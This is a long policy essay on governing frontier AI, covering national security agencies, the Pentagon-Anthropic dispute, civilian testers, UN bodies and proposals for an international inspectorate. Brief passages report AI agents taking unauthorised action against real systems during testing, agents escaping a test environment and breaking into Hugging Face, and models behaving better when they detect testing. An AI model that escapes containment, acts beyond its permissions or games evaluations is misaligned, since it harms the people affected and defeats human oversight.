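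The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* notes that Trump has not said what powers the force will have. It has no known power to inspect a model, delay a release or fine a company. STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) describes a review of how the government handles AI incidents and how it could respond better under its existing authorities. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that the initiative lacked a lasting strategy authorised by Congress. Her complaint is a problem for Kratsios's case, which depends on legislators making the rules. The force could still help legislators by recommending a law, and a duty to report security breaches would be a sensible start.

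Its leadership is unusual for a body with such a broad task. DiMolfetta (2026), in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, observes that the head of the intelligence agencies will lead discussions about domestic technology and the economy. None of the four leaders runs a department responsible for health, education or help for people who lose their jobs. They may consult those departments, but people tend to notice the kinds of problems they know. Clayton has already said that "the risk of not being first is high", treating speed as a form of safety. An intelligence chief has good reason to worry about rivals getting ahead, but a labour minister would probably worry more about how quickly companies were replacing their staff.

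### What security agencies offer

There is still a strong case for involving intelligence agencies. They study how hostile states attack computer systems, employ people who can read secret evidence, and are used to acting before the evidence is complete. A civilian institute might discover that a model can write malicious code but not know that a foreign government is already using similar code. Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI* cites a *Washington Post* report that the agencies want a larger part in evaluating advanced models for similar reasons.

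A dispute over cryptography shows both the value of security agencies' knowledge and the trouble with it. In early December 2026 *The New York Times* reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's own, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit any further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found, which they say pose no immediate threat to the public. Their joint statement of 5 December announced no pause. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

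Encryption protects bank transfers, medical records and private messages, so somebody has to decide who should hear about a weakness in it and when. Few civilian regulators could judge this as well as the NSA. But the NSA also breaks codes, and it can exploit a weakness that nobody else knows about. Outsiders cannot tell whether the agency wants to protect them or to keep an advantage, and it may well want both. Shafi Goldwasser, a leading cryptographer, argued for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

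The NSA is a powerful intelligence agency, but even on a subject at the centre of its mandate it could only make a request, and the companies decided how to respond. A law could give it the power to order a pause, but the public would then need a way to check whether the agency used that power for their benefit.

### When the state is also the customer

Governments both buy and regulate AI, and these roles conflicted in a 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic's terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted AI suppliers to accept any lawful use.

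The Pentagon held that elected officials and the law should decide how the armed forces use what they buy, and that a supplier should not have a veto over military operations. Anthropic replied that today's models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. It added that AI could combine scattered, individually harmless data into a detailed picture of anyone's life, which lawmakers did not foresee when they wrote existing surveillance law.

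On 27 February 2026, after Anthropic refused to drop the two restrictions, Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage or spy on military systems. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon the same night. Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in California blocked the government's measures later that month while the case continued, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation under a different law. By December the NSA, part of the Pentagon, was dealing with Anthropic over cryptography.

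The Pentagon starts with a stronger claim to legitimacy than Anthropic because it answers to an elected president, so it would be strange if a company's terms of service became the main limit on American military power. That argument is much weaker for domestic surveillance, where voters need protection from their own government. A defence ministry that sets the rules for its own surveillance tools has a conflict of interest, even if every official involved is honest.

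The dispute also showed that a government that is a large customer can punish a company without passing a law, by cancelling contracts and warning others away. Officials used this power to demand fewer restrictions, though they could also use it to demand more safety testing. Anthropic could at least challenge them before independent judges, which a company in China could hardly expect to do.

### A Manhattan Project for AI

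Some people have proposed that the state go further and build the most powerful systems itself. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* that the US government would take charge of developing superintelligence by 2027 or 2028, because start-ups could not keep the technology safe from foreign spies. That November the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that built the first atomic bombs. The programme would aim to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or exceed people at most intellectual work.

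A government that owned an AI model would have authority over it without having to ask for access or persuade a company to delay a release. It could protect the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it, with the methods used for military secrets. If one government project replaced several competing companies, its managers could also pause to run more tests without worrying that a domestic rival would overtake them.

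*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, argues that foreign rivals would not stand by while the United States built an AI system that could dominate them. They could spy on the project, sabotage its training runs, attack its power supply or, in the worst case, bomb its data centres. The project would be hard to hide because large data centres use a lot of electricity and give off heat that satellites can detect. The paper calls the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and argues that states should use it to discourage any bid for a monopoly.

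This is a strong objection to a race for dominance but a weaker one to public ownership. China would also have reason to fear a private American company with the same model, especially if it expected the US government to take control of the company in an emergency. State ownership probably increases that fear, because it removes any doubt about whose purposes the system will serve. But a government that owned the system could also slow development and invite inspection, which is harder to arrange when several companies are competing.

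Forethought, a non-profit research organisation, compared one project with several in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). Merging Western projects would end the race between them, but a larger and more official effort might intensify the race with China. It is also unclear whether security would improve, because a single project would have fewer entry points to guard but would be a more attractive target for thieves. Forethought leaned against centralisation mainly because it would concentrate power. When several developers have comparable models, each can notice and resist another's abuses, and the government can regulate them all from outside, whereas a single state project would give the same people control of both the model and the government.

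This is the more persuasive of the two replies, since it would apply even if no foreign rival existed. But it depends on the companies and the government checking each other. If the companies wanted the same contracts or shared blind spots, having several of them would help less than Forethought hoped. The Trump administration has so far left development to private companies. Kratsios told the UN that "responsible companies" would build superintelligence, and under a White House accord the companies largely police themselves.

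### Civilian testers and regulators

Civilian bodies avoid some of these conflicts, because they neither spy nor fight. One such body, the European Commission's AI Office, supervises the developers of general-purpose models under the European Union's AI Act. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model, order changes and, if necessary, have it withdrawn from the European market. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

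It is less certain whether those powers will change how companies build models, and Schwab and colleagues describe two opposing views. One is that Europe's data-protection law changed companies' behaviour worldwide because they had to rebuild systems that were too expensive to run in two versions, whereas an AI company can sell the same model everywhere and write extra documents only for its European customers. The other is that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models apply to the model itself, so adopting them everywhere is cheaper than making a special version for Europe. The second view seems right for rules that change how a developer trains a model, but a company can easily limit its compliance to Europe when a rule only requires a report.

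Britain's AI Security Institute has the expertise that the European office is still building. The UK government's *We must ensure AI strengthens peace and security* (2025) claimed that the institute had more dedicated researchers than any comparable body in the world. Schwab and colleagues report that in July 2026 the institute published an account of AI agents that took unauthorised action against real systems and people during testing. It counted 19 such events in ten evaluation runs. The institute could only warn the developer and tell the public, whereas a regulator with legal power might have ordered the developer to fix the problem before selling the model.

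The American counterpart, CAISI, is in much the same position. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it in 2025 and put more emphasis on standards and national security. Developers give it access to their models under voluntary agreements. Its staff can tell a company or another department what they have found, but they cannot stop the company from going ahead.

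Government bodies that test AI often lack the power to act on the results. Schwab and colleagues examined the laws, guidance and strategies of 20 jurisdictions, including the EU, that have no frontier developer of their own. They looked for duties to assess serious risks, ways of evaluating models, prohibitions, and duties to report incidents. Sixteen of the 20 had provisions in at least three of these four areas. But only 22 percent of all the provisions were in binding law. Almost every body set up to evaluate AI lacked the power to act on what it found, and no jurisdiction outside the EU legally required developers to have their models evaluated.

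Four in five of the bodies involved had mandates older than general-purpose AI, so they tend to supervise banks, online platforms or other users of a model rather than the company that trained it. Prohibitions were nearly four times as likely to concern how a system is used as what it can do, so officials often have to wait for harm before they can enforce anything. Eleven jurisdictions had at least one provision in each of the four areas, but only five had more than one in each. The study shows that most states have done little, but it can't show how much a determined state could do because it leaves out the United States and China, where governments have the most direct power over developers.

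Medicine is a useful comparison because one agency can both test products and act on the results. By early 2025, according to Rost, the FDA had authorised more than 1,250 medical devices that use AI, about three quarters of them in radiology. Rost rates the FDA's accountability as strong because outsiders can see the evidence, manufacturers have to justify their products, and the agency can impose consequences. However, most of these devices do one narrow job, and the FDA had not authorised any that used generative AI. A reviewer can check the results of a program that looks for tumours against patients' actual diagnoses. No equivalent check exists for a general-purpose model, which may also behave better when it detects that it is being tested.

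Companies are more likely to be candid with a tester that cannot punish them, an advantage DARPA also has as a funder. But this works only while companies want to cooperate, and they will be least willing when a test might delay a valuable product. It would be better to make access compulsory and let a separate regulator decide what to do with the results. Schwab and colleagues argue that countries can close gaps of this kind without waiting for an international agreement, and the European example suggests they are right, at least for countries whose markets are too large for developers to abandon.

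### Power over people at home and abroad

A state that controls frontier AI also has an army, a police force and the power to tax. Rost uses the philosopher Philip Pettit's test that nobody should be able to interfere in other people's lives at will, without those people having an effective way to challenge it. Democracies try to meet this test with courts, elections and a free press. They also have a less formal protection, because a leader who wants to break the law needs soldiers and officials who are willing to help. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could weaken this protection by doing the work of people who might have refused.

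A company that alone had such a system could misuse it too, but a government can usually restrain a company. Governments themselves face much weaker restraints, which is a reason to spread the work among institutions that do not all answer to the same person. Clayton's force reports to the president and his chief of staff, whereas a regulator created by Congress would also answer to Congress and the courts.

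Secrecy makes all of these checks harder to use. Security agencies have good reasons to hide how an attack works, but someone independent has to hear those reasons. Legislators and judges with security clearances can do this for some intelligence programmes, but they would need their own technical advisers to question an agency about a frontier model. Otherwise they would have to rely on the agency's account of what the model can do.

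None of this helps people in other countries, who have no more say over these bodies than they have over DARPA. American courts protect Americans best, and the restriction on surveillance that Anthropic defended against the Pentagon covered only Americans. At the 2025 Security Council meeting where Kratsios rejected global governance, Sierra Leone's foreign minister said the world needed a global framework to limit the power that a few countries and companies would otherwise have over everyone else.

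## The United Nations and its existing bodies

People in most countries have no say over the American and Chinese bodies that could oversee frontier AI, but their governments have a say in the United Nations, where each of the 193 member states has a vote in the General Assembly. The UN now also has a scientific panel on AI and an annual meeting about how to govern the technology.

The UN bodies in which every state has a vote can do little more than advise. The Security Council can give binding orders, but only 15 states sit on it, and five of them can each veto almost any decision. A proposal to put the UN in charge of AI could therefore mean either an advisory forum of all states or a small council whose decisions bind them.

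### What each body can legally do

Articles 10 to 14 of the Charter of the United Nations (1945), its founding treaty, set out the General Assembly's main powers. The Assembly may discuss anything the Charter covers and make recommendations to states or to the Security Council. It may also start studies and encourage the development of international law, which has often meant drafting treaties. While the Council is dealing with a dispute, the Assembly may not make recommendations on it unless the Council asks. These articles do not let the Assembly give orders to states or companies.

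The Assembly has more control over the UN itself. It approves the budget and can create new bodies, so it could vote to open an office for testing AI models. It could not force any developer to give that office access to its models. A treaty could require access, but it would bind only the states that joined it.

The Security Council can go much further, because under Article 25 of the UN Charter every member agrees to carry out its decisions. Before using its strongest powers, the Council must find a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression (Article 39). It can then call for temporary measures (Article 40), impose sanctions such as a trade embargo (Article 41) or authorise military force (Article 42). Article 2(7) bars the UN from intervening in essentially domestic matters, except through these enforcement measures. The Council could therefore decide that a model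 trained in Texas threatened peace elsewhere and, on paper, order every state to stop selling chips to its developer, even though training the model looks like a domestic matter.

Article 27 makes that very unlikely. A decision needs nine votes out of 15, and it fails if any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) votes against it. Most frontier developers are based in the United States and China. The veto doesn't apply to procedural questions, such as whether to put a subject on the agenda, so one permanent member cannot stop the Council from discussing AI.

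The UN's specialised agencies have their own treaties, members and budgets. The International Telecommunication Union administers binding rules on radio frequencies, which states accept because two countries broadcasting on the same frequency would interfere with each other's signals. The International Civil Aviation Organization sets safety standards for aircraft, and a country that departs from one has to tell the others. UNESCO, the agency for education, science and culture, adopted a non-binding recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021. These agencies can deal with AI in their own fields, and the International Labour Organization can do the same for AI at work, but none of them has a mandate over general-purpose models as such.

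### Resolution 1540 and rules for everyone

The Security Council normally responds to a particular crisis, but in April 2004 it made a rule for every country, with no end date. Two months earlier the Pakistani scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan had confessed to passing nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The main weapons treaties restrained governments, and diplomats worried that these treaties left too much room for smugglers and terrorists.

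The Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 unanimously under Chapter VII of the Charter. The resolution requires every state to outlaw attempts by private groups or individuals to make, acquire or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to guard dangerous materials and control their export. A committee reviews governments' reports on what they have done and helps to find assistance for those that need it.

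Many governments agreed with the aim but disliked the method, because states usually take on new duties by negotiating a treaty and then ratifying it at home. Instead, the Security Council's 15 members had written a rule for all other states, and the five members that could veto any change to it were the five that the main nuclear treaty recognises as nuclear powers. Pakistan, then an elected member of the Council, argued that such a body should not legislate for the world. India, which had no seat, made a similar complaint. The sponsors replied that a treaty would take years. They also let each state choose its own laws and made clear that the text did not authorise force against a state that fell short, and Pakistan eventually voted for it.

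Resolution 1540 already covers a terrorist who uses an AI model to design a virus, because the prohibition applies whatever tools the terrorist uses. The Council could go further by finding that AI-assisted bioterrorism threatens the peace and ordering every state to make developers test whether their models could assist it. That could be much quicker than a treaty. But Pakistan's complaint would have more force than it did in 2004, since the United States and China could veto any rule that hurt their own companies and still impose rules on everyone else. In Scharpf's terms, such a rule might have good output legitimacy but very little input legitimacy. The Council would also need national governments to enforce the rule, and many of them employ nobody who could test a frontier model.

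### The Scientific Panel

The UN's present AI bodies grew out of an advisory group that Secretary-General António Guterres appointed in 2023. In September 2024 the member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, a set of non-binding commitments on technology that included creating a scientific panel and a dialogue on AI. They took another 11 months to agree on the details, which are in the General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), better known as resolution 79/325. The Assembly adopted it without a vote on 26 August 2025.

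Under the resolution, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. Guterres had to hold an open call and recommend a list of members, balancing expertise, geography and gender. No more than two members could share a nationality or an affiliation, and nobody who worked for the UN could join. Candidates had to disclose any conflicts of interest. According to the United Nations, there were more than 2,600 candidates.

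In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the people on the list, this time by a vote of 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. One of the two co-chairs must come from a developed country and the other from a developing one. The members chose Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and a pioneer of modern AI, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize.

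The Panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, less than five months after the vote. It covers seven areas, including the economy, security, human rights and child safety. A full report is due in 2027. At the launch, the United Nations explained the Panel's view that governments need evidence to regulate AI well, but by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act. Bengio added that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable systems will not cause catastrophic harm.

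The Panel can also publish shorter briefs between its annual reports. A September brief described how AI agents built by OpenAI had escaped from a testing environment in July and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Publishing an account within about two months is fast for a UN body.

The Panel's annual report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so it can explain a danger but cannot tell governments which law to pass. The Panel draws together existing research and has no right to examine a model or question a company. It may not deal with military AI. The resolution gives governments no right to approve the report's wording, whereas they do approve the summaries of the UN's climate panel, the IPCC. This should keep the AI Panel quicker and more independent, but the IPCC's slow process makes it awkward for a government to deny a sentence about climate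 science that it has already approved.

### The Global Dialogue

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings together governments, companies, researchers and civil society for up to two days a year. The first meeting, led by the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 and drew on more than 1,500 written submissions. Its four themes were the opportunities of AI, unequal access to it, safety and human rights. The second will be in New York in May 2027.

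The Dialogue cannot adopt binding rules. Its co-chairs write a summary that nobody has to act on. The New York meeting may produce something firmer, because the co-chairs must hold talks there among governments to find "common understandings" on what international AI governance should cover first. These will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact during the Assembly session that begins in September 2027, when members may also decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue should continue. Both bodies are therefore easy to correct or end. The Panel may have published only one full report by the time of the review.

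Of the five functions of a steward, the Panel performs only risk assessment, using evidence that others have gathered. The Dialogue might eventually help governments to agree on standards. Neither body steers research, verifies compliance or enforces anything. Governments probably would not have adopted the resolution without a vote if it had given the bodies these powers. The American vote against the Panel's members suggests that even these modest bodies were close to the limit of what Washington would accept.

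### The Security Council meeting of 23 September 2026

Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) lists formal Security Council meetings on AI that Britain called in July 2023 and the United States in December 2024. South Korea held another in September 2025. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that the meeting France called on 23 September 2026 was the first to focus on the safety of increasingly capable systems, including the chance that people might lose control of them. It also explains France's legal argument that AI falls within the Council's responsibility for peace because it makes expert knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses easier to get, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry.

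France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired the meeting. A European diplomat quoted in The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN* gave a more dramatic reason for it, asking whether interacting algorithms could one day start a war. That general worry is plausible and is enough for a discussion, but before imposing measures the Council would have to find an actual threat to the peace under Article 39. It has done little to work out when an AI system would count as one.

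Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face briefed the members. According to *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, Bengio wanted a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way of reporting one. Altman asked for common standards for measuring models' capabilities and risks. Amodei proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with ways for states to verify each other's commitments. Delangue, whose company had been the victim in July, wanted developers to share full records of what their agents do. He thought the greatest danger was that only a few companies and countries would have powerful AI.

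These requests are fairly modest. They would require governments to agree on definitions, tests and ways of warning each other, much of which could happen without a global regulator. Asharq Al-Awsat's *عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي يحذّرون من «أخطار وجودية»* reports that Amodei said he had come to the Council because the dangers were too serious to leave to ministries of the economy or communications.

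China asked for more than the executives did. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, called for a consensus-based system of global governance as soon as possible. CNews' *Китай попытался перехватить контроль над ИИ у США* (2026), a Russian report on the meeting, lists technical standards, better regulation and emergency measures among his requests. He also accused "certain major Powers" of seeking digital hegemony, according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*, and said that big technology companies should submit to legal regulation and public oversight. El Balad's *الصين* reported that in November he again urged support for the UN as the main channel for governing technology.

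In a system based on consensus, China could block any rule it disliked, so Fu was not offering to accept a UN steward that could overrule his government. China also risks little by taking this position while the United States rejects global governance outright. A concrete request, such as allowing outside testers into a Chinese laboratory, would test how serious the position is.

The other permanent members also disagreed. Barrot urged states to write common rules within the UN. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, wanted rigorous testing and more openness from companies. In the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he promised to make AI central to Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies. According to 尚 and 谭's (2026) report for Xinhua, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, Russia's deputy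 ambassador said that each state should decide its own controls and that any talks should be among governments and by consensus. On the main question, then, Russia was closer to the United States than to China.

### What Guterres has asked for

Shortly before the General Assembly's annual debate in September, Guterres named runaway AI as one of three existential threats, alongside the climate crisis and growing inequality. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he told the Council on 24 November that he wanted minimum requirements for frontier systems, common methods of evaluating and verifying risks, and a multilateral framework for managing those risks with "credible and independent oversight". He compared AI with aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, which in his view earned people's trust because somebody held their makers to account.

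Guterres wants states to use the Panel and the Dialogue to build this cooperation. The two bodies could help governments agree on what the dangers are. But authorities in the industries he mentioned can ground an aircraft, withdraw a drug or inspect a reactor, and neither UN body has comparable powers over AI models. His proposal would need a much stronger institution or national regulators willing to act on shared findings.

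### The case for the UN

The best argument for the UN is that nearly every state already belongs to it. A new organisation would have to persuade states to join, and its founders would probably write the rules to suit themselves. At the UN, a government with no frontier developer can raise a problem, propose a text and vote on it. Many governments want to do so, and AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in the General Assembly's general debate in September 2026, up from five in 2022.

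Who holds stewardship over AI affects which problems get attention. Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in the UN's AI negotiations, cites cancer-detection systems that misdiagnose people in poorer countries because their developers trained them on data from rich ones. A developer may have little commercial reason to fix that. In *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global?*, Oweke argues that the UN could at least coordinate international agreements on health, war and food, and might eventually help spread enforceable law.

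Fear of exclusion is strong in Africa. At the Council's 2025 debate, Somalia's president warned of "digital colonialism" and Algeria's foreign minister said the continent refused to become a "lab rat", according to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*. A body run by Washington or Beijing alone would struggle to calm those fears, even if its engineers were excellent.

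The UN also starts with a good deal of existing law. The Charter restricts the use of force whether a soldier or a program picks the target. Human rights treaties limit what a state may do with surveillance, and the Biological Weapons Convention applies to a pathogen that an AI model helped to design. These rules don't require new negotiations, but states do need to agree on how they apply to AI, and someone has to detect violations.

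By Buchanan and Keohane's standard, the UN has a fairly good claim to legitimacy for some jobs, because it provides a place where nearly all the affected states take part, which no other candidate can. Its claim is much weaker for testing and enforcement, where it would have to show that it could do the work.

### The veto

The obvious objection is that the Security Council will never act against the countries that matter most. The United States could veto any order to shut down an American model that caused serious harm abroad, and China could do the same for a Chinese one. The Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* found that the permanent members are too divided to create even a small body under the Council to deal with AI. Security Council Report's *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026) also attributes the scarcity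 of formal Council agreements on technology to divisions among these members.

Defenders of the UN can point out that much of its work is not subject to the veto. The General Assembly appointed the Panel over American opposition, and the Panel can publish findings that embarrass any government. The permanent members have also cooperated when they feared the same people, as they did in 2004. Terrorists who used AI to make a virus would threaten China as much as the United States.

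Both points are correct, so the Security Council might impose rules on private misuse, where its permanent members have common enemies, but it is close to useless against a permanent member that builds something dangerous itself or lets one of its companies do so. A steward has to guard against both dangers, and Bengio and Amodei described the second as a loss of control.

### Autonomous weapons and the pace of consensus

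The Stimson Center, an American research institute, observes that diplomats designed many UN procedures in the age of the telegram. The talks on autonomous weapons show how such procedures can affect efforts to govern AI.

Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers, began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014. They set up a formal group of experts in 2016 and agreed on 11 guiding principles in 2019. In 2023 they asked the group to work out the elements of a possible agreement in time for the treaty's review conference in November 2026. They did not say whether the agreement should be binding.

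Guterres had pressed for a binding treaty by 2026, but on 24 November 2026, in the month of the review conference, he was still urging states to launch the negotiations. When the discussions began in 2014, no system could write a working program from a plain description. Twelve years later such systems are common, and the diplomats have principles and draft language but no treaty.

The group works by consensus, so a few military powers can delay the rest, though most states would like to go faster. In December 2024 the General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further talks on the subject, and in November 2025 its disarmament committee backed another resolution by 156 votes to 5, with the United States and Russia opposed.

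States can leave a forum that requires consensus and negotiate in one that decides by vote. They did this in 2017, when a UN conference adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons only about four months after its first session. But no country with nuclear weapons has joined it. A ban on autonomous weapons that the main military powers did not join might still create some stigma, as supporters of the nuclear treaty hope theirs will, but it would not bind the armies most likely to use the weapons.

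The UN can also act quickly. The Security Council ordered every state to stop the financing of terrorism 17 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Its powerful members all wanted that result, and their agreement seems to matter more than the procedure. Autonomous weapons are a particularly hard case because states dislike giving up arms that their enemies might keep. Rules on civilian AI could be easier to agree on, but the difference may be smaller than it seems, because a model that finds flaws in software is useful to both a bank and an army.

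### Money

Resolution 79/325 directs the UN to support the Panel and the Dialogue "within existing resources", and those resources are shrinking. The Assembly approved a regular budget of $3.45 billion for 2026, down from $3.72 billion in 2025. At the end of 2025, members owed a record $1.57 billion in contributions, and in January 2026 Guterres warned them of "imminent financial collapse". In early February, UN officials said the United States owed the regular budget $2.19 billion, more than 95 percent of what all members then owed it.

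An accounting rule made the shortage worse by requiring the UN to credit unspent money to its members, even money it never received. Guterres told members that the organisation could run out of cash by July unless they paid what they owed or changed the rules. It was still operating in the autumn, but an organisation this short of cash will struggle to hire AI engineers, who can earn far more at a frontier company.

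A scientific panel doesn't cost much, since most of its members have other jobs. Testing frontier models would cost far more, because a UN inspectorate would need computing power, secure buildings and permanent staff.

The resolution also invites voluntary contributions from states, companies and foundations, and requires the UN to make them public. Disclosure is a sensible protection but may not be enough, since a panel that relied on AI companies for its travel budget might hesitate to criticise them. If the UN is to oversee these companies, its members should fund the work through their ordinary contributions, although the largest contributor has been slow to pay.

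### Technical access

Even with more money, the UN could not examine a frontier model unless someone gave it access. *Aware but Unwired* lists the Council's lack of regular access to technical experts as one of five gaps in its work on AI. The Panel partly fills this gap for the wider UN, but its members rely on published research and what companies choose to disclose. They may therefore learn about a dangerous ability only after the developer has finished studying it.

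Some of this would be fairly easy to improve. Security Council Report proposes an informal group of experts to help the Council, which would not require amending the Charter. National institutes such as Britain's could pass their test results to the Panel. Miliband said that the leading AI companies have committed to let governments see and assess their work, and governments could ask them to extend some of that access to the UN.

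Secrecy is a harder problem. If the Panel received a detailed account of how a model could break into a power grid, its 40 members from around the world would have to keep it from their own governments as well as from criminals. American officials would have good reason to doubt that every member could do so, as would Chinese officials if the results came from Chinese laboratories. The Panel's broad membership makes it representative, but it also makes secrets harder to keep. The Panel would do better to work with general findings, such as how often safeguards fail, while a smaller body handled the dangerous details.

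### Governments that nobody elected

The General Assembly represents people unequally because each state has one vote. Tuvalu, with about 10,000 inhabitants, has as many votes as India, with more than 1.4 billion. Many members are also not democracies, and a government that abuses its own citizens may vote on AI to protect itself from them.

This could affect the content of the rules. Security Council Report notes that some states prefer the term "information security", which covers harmful content as well as attacks on computers. Fu Cong's list of duties for technology companies included fighting misinformation and hate speech. Democracies also worry about false claims online, but a government that imprisons journalists could use a UN standard on AI misinformation to justify making chatbots repeat its version of events.

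Supporters of the UN can reasonably reply that an organisation of democracies would leave out China, which builds some of the world's most capable models, and would have no way to reach an agreement with Chinese laboratories. The Assembly's recommendations are also not binding, so a democracy can ignore a bad one. The Panel's members do not represent their governments, which partly protects its findings from the Assembly's politics.

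The objection to including authoritarian governments matters more for some tasks than others. Their reports of an escaped AI agent can be as useful as those from elected governments, and it would be foolish to refuse a warning because of who sent it. The objection is stronger for standards on what a model may say about politics, because the governments with the most to hide would help write them.

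## A new international agency for AI

The UN's existing bodies can't examine a frontier model without its developer's permission. Governments could get round this by signing a treaty that creates a new organisation with its own inspectors. The idea is usually called an "IAEA for AI", after the nuclear inspectorate, though people often use the phrase for quite different bodies. Some would settle for a forum where countries agree on common tests, while others want inspectors who can enter data centres and find out what they are being used for.

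Inspectors would add the most to what the UN already has, but they would also be the hardest part of the agency to set up. Some of the equipment they need does not exist, and the United States and China, where they would have the most to inspect, have not agreed to let them in.

### The proposals

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes four possible bodies, each with precedents in existing organisations. Its eleven authors included staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, as well as Bengio, who now co-chairs the UN's Scientific Panel.

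| Body | Main job | Precedents | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Help experts agree on opportunities and risks | The UN's climate panel | Limited research and political pressure |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set safety standards, help countries adopt them and perhaps check compliance | The IAEA and the International Civil Aviation Organization | Persuading states to join and keeping the standards current |
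| Frontier AI Collaborative | Give underserved countries access to advanced AI | Gavi, which supplies vaccines to poorer countries | Sharing useful systems without spreading dangerous ones |
| AI Safety Project | Bring researchers together to make AI safer | CERN, the European physics laboratory | Getting access to models without draining talent from the companies |

Parts of this scheme now exist. The Scientific Panel does much of the Commission's job, and national agencies such as DARPA and ARIA pay for safety research. The biggest missing part is the Governance Organization. Ho and colleagues were cautious about whether it could monitor countries on opposite sides of a major geopolitical divide, but they thought rival powers might still share an interest in safety.

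*International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) reviews existing proposals and sorts them into seven models. An institution could build scientific consensus, build political consensus and set norms, coordinate national policies, enforce standards or restrictions, stabilise a crisis and respond to emergencies, carry out joint research, or distribute the benefits of AI. Separating these roles is useful because a country might accept one and reject another. For example, a government may send officials to discuss common rules but refuse entry to a team that enforces them.

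Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, combined several of the jobs in a plan with four institutions. Governments would start by regulating developers at home. A company would have to notify its government before a very large training run, protect the model from theft, report how it used its data centres and let outsiders test the result. An International AI Agency would monitor these national regulatory systems and help its members get access to AI. A Secure Chips Agreement would bar countries from importing advanced chips unless the agency had certified their regulation. Finally, the United States and its allies could train frontier models in a joint project with companies.

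The plan relies on offering countries chips, which they badly want, in return for joining. Belfield also thinks the chip supply chain is easier to control than the nuclear one. Each of the sensitive items that nuclear exporters watch has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies.

Belfield's plan predates January 2025, when Trump revoked the executive order that required American developers to report their largest training runs. The plan would also require the US government to give an international agency some say over who can buy American chips, and the government has shown no sign of wanting to. Belfield concedes that the plan would make much less sense if progress in AI stopped depending on huge amounts of computing power in a few places.

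### How nuclear inspections work

The IAEA opened in 1957, after the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy. Most of its inspections now take place under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which came into force in 1970. A country without nuclear weapons that joins the NPT promises not to build any and agrees to let inspectors check.

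The process is a kind of audit. The country declares what nuclear material it has and where it keeps it. Inspectors check these records against what they can count, weigh and sample, and they leave seals and cameras so that nobody can move anything unnoticed between visits. They look for missing amounts large enough to matter, which for plutonium the agency sets at 8 kilograms, roughly enough for one bomb. If the figures don't match and the country can't explain why, the matter goes to the agency's 35-country Board of Governors. The Board can tell the country to fix the problem and can report the country to the Security Council for possible sanctions.

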